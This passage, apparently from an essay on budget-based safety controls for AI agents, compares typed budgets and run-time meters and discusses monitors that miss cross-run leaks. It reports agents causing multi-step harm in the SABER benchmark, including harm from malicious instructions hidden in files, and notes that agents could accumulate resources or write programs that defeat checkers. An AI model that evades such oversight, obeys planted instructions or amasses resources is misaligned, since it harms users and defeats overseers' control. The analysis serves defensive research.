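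If an action has no bound, the interface has to refuse it or substitute something safer. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, suggests choosing the substitutes in advance. For example, instead of paying an invoice, the agent drafts a payment for a person to approve. This preserves the limit, but the agent no longer finishes the job on its own.

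### Refills, and agents that earn

Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, reports a case in which a budget refilled automatically. Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, paid for his AI coding sessions from a wallet that charged his card another $1,000 whenever it was empty. He found that a weekend's coding had cost $1,000. Many of his employees needed approval to exceed their spending limits, but he had no limit.

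The agent didn't break any rule, since Jenkins had chosen the setting. A wallet like this never has a negative balance, but if it starts with $1,000, k refills let the agent spend $1,000 × (k + 1). The money comes from an outside authority, as premise 3 requires, but the agent's own spending determines when it arrives. So the premise has to mean that someone outside the system approves each refill or caps the number in advance. With at most three refills, the agent could spend up to $4,000. A type checker can prove that the agent's program never creates a budget, but the setting on the card is outside the program.

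Another problem is how to treat money the agent earns. Suppose the purchasing agent starts with $500, buys chairs at $60 each and resells them at $90. The table shows three ways to handle the income.

| What happens to the income | Chairs traded | Spent | Earned | Cash the agent holds at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It goes into the agent's savings account, which the agent can't spend from | 8 | $480 | $720 | $740 |
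| It goes back into the budget | 100 | $6,000 | $9,000 | $3,500 |
| It goes back into the budget until the agent has $1,000, and the company takes the rest | 100 | $6,000 | $9,000 | $1,000 |

With the savings account, spending stays under $500, but the agent ends up with $740. When the income goes back into the budget, the agent spends twelve times its initial budget without its balance ever falling below zero. Its customers are refilling the budget without approval from anyone at the company.

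In general,

holdings = initial budget + income − spending.

An AI system can accumulate resources without exceeding a cap on spending. For example, an agent that sold software it had written could hold a million dollars without spending anything. A spending cap can limit how much a system wastes, but limiting how much it accumulates requires a separate cap on holdings.

A typed budget could limit how much money an agent accumulates by treating room for more money as a second resource. An agent with a $1,000 ceiling that starts with $500 in cash has $500 of room. Receiving $90 uses $90 of room, and spending $60 frees $60. The compiler would reject a program that accepts a payment without enough room for it. A meter could apply the same rule while the program runs.

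Neither a checker nor a meter can bound what an agent accumulates without help from the bank, because other people can pay into the agent's account without being asked. The value of what the agent owns can also change. Shares that cost $60 might be worth $6,000 a year later without the agent taking any action that a checker or meter could refuse.

### When the whole exceeds the sum

Typed budgets usually add up the amounts assigned to each operation, but harm often isn't additive. Five details about a patient may together identify them even if no single detail does. Suppose the harm from disclosing k details about the same person is k² units. Each detail on its own causes 1 unit of harm, so five certificates that each cover one detail allow for a total of 5 units, but disclosing all five details causes 25.

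Chen has a way to make such costs add up. Let Φ(E) be the total cost of an exposure E, such as the number of details already disclosed. The interface charges each action for the increase it causes:

charge = Φ(exposure after the action) − Φ(exposure before it).

The five disclosures now use 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 units of the budget, for a total of 25. This is the telescoping sum from amortized analysis, used to measure harm instead of computing time. An agent can't reduce the total by splitting a large disclosure into small ones, because it depends only on the starting and final exposures.

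The method fails if the agent can reset its exposure. Five sessions that each disclose one detail would use 5 units, as would five helpers with separate accounts. Chen therefore says that contracts must treat all sessions and agents under common control as one group.

It also assumes that the order of actions doesn't matter, so it can't distinguish reading secrets before sending an email from reading them afterwards. To make that distinction, the interface needs a record of past actions, such as the session's secrecy level. A meter can keep this record as well as a type system can.

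### Totals that miss the harm

Even if the first four premises hold, the budget may limit the wrong thing. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested one case where a running total was right and analysed another where it is useless.

In the first case, an agent worked with a user's calendar. The user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure, and each disclosure was allowed on its own. The agent, running Qwen3-30B, exceeded the total limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task only reduced this to 20 of 60. Alternatively, a plain run-time meter that kept a running total of disclosures instead of dollars left no violations and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

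The second case involves a scheduling assistant that may tell people when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. Suppose two runs differ only in the reason for one busy slot:

- If it is an ordinary meeting, the assistant offers slot 10.
- If it is a confidential interview, the assistant offers slot 11.

Anyone who knows the pattern can learn about the interview from the reply, even though each reply looks harmless because both slots are free in both runs.

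Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor can't detect any violation of this kind if it checks only one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. A compliant assistant might offer slot 11 every time, whatever the reason. Flagging that reply would be a false alarm, so the monitor must allow it, and the same is true of slot 10. Keeping a running total doesn't help, because neither run discloses too much.

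Nine language models also judged the two runs. When they judged one action at a time, eight never blocked anything in 30 trials each, and Kimi-K2.6 blocked something in three. When they saw both runs together, eight detected the problem in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17. The proof doesn't show that agents often leak information like this, and an audit of 80 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no such leak.

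A company can accept false alarms or compare several runs. It can also prevent the leak by choosing the slot using only the list of free times. Types are well suited to enforcing this, because a pure function that receives only that list must return the same slot whatever the reasons are. The type checker analyzes the program and proves a property of every pair of runs, as Fuzz does for pairs of databases, whereas a meter measures only the run in progress. However, the checker also rejects some harmless programs, such as one that reads the reason but offers the same slot either way.

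*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a test of coding agents, shows how much harm can occur within a budget. It ran 13 models on 716 tasks in simulated software projects, each containing a hazard such as a malicious instruction in a file or a warning against the obvious approach. The table shows how often three of the models caused harm, excluding runs in which the model failed or refused without good reason.

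| Model | Any harm | Harm that took several coordinated steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.7% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7% | 37.6% |

On the tasks with hidden malicious instructions, 23.0 percent of runs across all the models caused harm through several steps. Another language model identified much of this multi-step harm, including cases where each step looked harmless, so the figures depend partly on its judgement. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary work because every task was designed to be hazardous. Newer models may also do better.

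Every run had a step limit, and the harm happened within that limit. A dollar cap wouldn't have helped much, since deleting a shared folder costs nothing. For Opus 4.6, about nine in ten harmful runs did not involve coordinated steps, so better checks on individual actions would prevent more harm than a limit on any running total. For DeepSeek-R1, 44 percent of harmful runs involved coordinated steps.

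### Budgeting risk itself

If dollars are the wrong quantity, a company could try to budget the risk of harm directly. In Chen's proposal, the interface estimates how much riskier each action is than its safe substitute, and the estimate is meant to err on the high side. The interface refuses the action if the estimate exceeds the remaining risk budget, and otherwise deducts the estimate from the budget. If there is at least a 99 percent chance that every estimate is high enough, there is at least the same chance that the total added risk stays within the initial budget.

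Risk budgets use the same arithmetic as money budgets, but risk estimates are much less reliable than quoted prices, which suppliers have to honour. If the true risks are ten times the estimates, a budget of 100 units allows 1,000 units of actual risk. Chen suggests taking the estimates from simulations, causal models or records of past behaviour, but notes that the usual way of calibrating them generally fails once the agent's choices depend on the estimates. An agent that looks for low-risk actions will tend to find those whose risk is underestimated. Kaptein and colleagues, who assign each proposed action a probability of violating company policy, list calibration as an open problem.

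Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, take their numbers from recorded runs. Their system scores each proposed action and stops the agent when a score passes a threshold. To choose the threshold, they replay n recorded runs and count how many would have caused harm before the system stopped them. They pick the highest threshold for which

(1 + harmful runs) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the acceptable rate of harm. With 492 recorded runs and an α of 5 percent, the threshold can let through at most 23 harmful runs.

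They also show that it matters whether a budget counts harmful actions or harmful runs. If an agent leaks a file once in a run of 20 actions, only 5 percent of its actions are harmful, but the leak has still happened. When they calibrated a guard on the rate of harmful actions, that rate stayed within the budget. But in three of the four results they highlight, as many runs caused harm (between 13.3 and 22.5 percent) as with no guard. Guards calibrated on whole runs kept the average rate of harmful runs within the budget, but at strict settings these guards stopped almost every run, so the agents got little done.

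The guarantee holds on average, and only if future runs resemble the recorded ones. A new model or a new kind of attack could break that assumption. The guarantee also covers only the five types of harm that the researchers' rules detect, and nobody has independently checked how often those rules are wrong. Limiting the risk of each run also doesn't limit the total harm, just as certifying each purchase didn't limit the purchasing agent's total. With a 5 percent limit per run, a company that makes 1,000 runs a day should expect up to 50 harmful ones every day.

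### Does undecidability rule this out?

The objection that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is safe would defeat the project regardless of its premises. It rests on the same reasoning as a result known since the 1930s, that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches for an even number above two that isn't the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a checker that always gave the right answer would have to settle the conjecture.

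Real computers have limited time and memory, so whether an agent is safe is decidable in principle, but it can still be hard to decide. Franco and Gershenson prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for agents with such limits, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Pérez-Acle shows that if programs may run for at most T steps, a checker that is always right must sometimes do about as much work as running the program for all T steps. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

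These results concern checkers that must accept every safe program and reject every unsafe one. A budget only requires rejecting the unsafe ones, so a sound type checker can also reject harmless programs, as it did with the ten purchases at $20 each. Pérez-Acle proves that such a checker can meet all its obligations if some checkable list of programs includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, already works this way.

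A meter doesn't have to predict what a program will do. Suppose the purchasing agent has a budget of $500 and writes a program that will buy a $600 desk if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. A type checker rejects the program because it can't prove that the purchase will never happen. A meter lets the search run and refuses the order if the program places one. The two can also work together if the program checks its balance before ordering, because the type checker can then accept it without knowing how the search will end.

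The share of safe programs that a checker rejects depends on the programs. In one of Pérez-Acle's experiments, a crude rule that rejected any program containing a forbidden instruction accepted 71.9 percent of the safe programs with three internal states, but only 47.3 percent of those with five. In another, running each of 2.2 million random programs for 128 steps caught every unsafe one, so hard cases rarely arise by accident. But programs written to defeat a particular checker succeeded every time, unless the checker did as much work as a full run. AI agents could learn to write such programs, which a sound checker will reject but a checker that guesses may accept.
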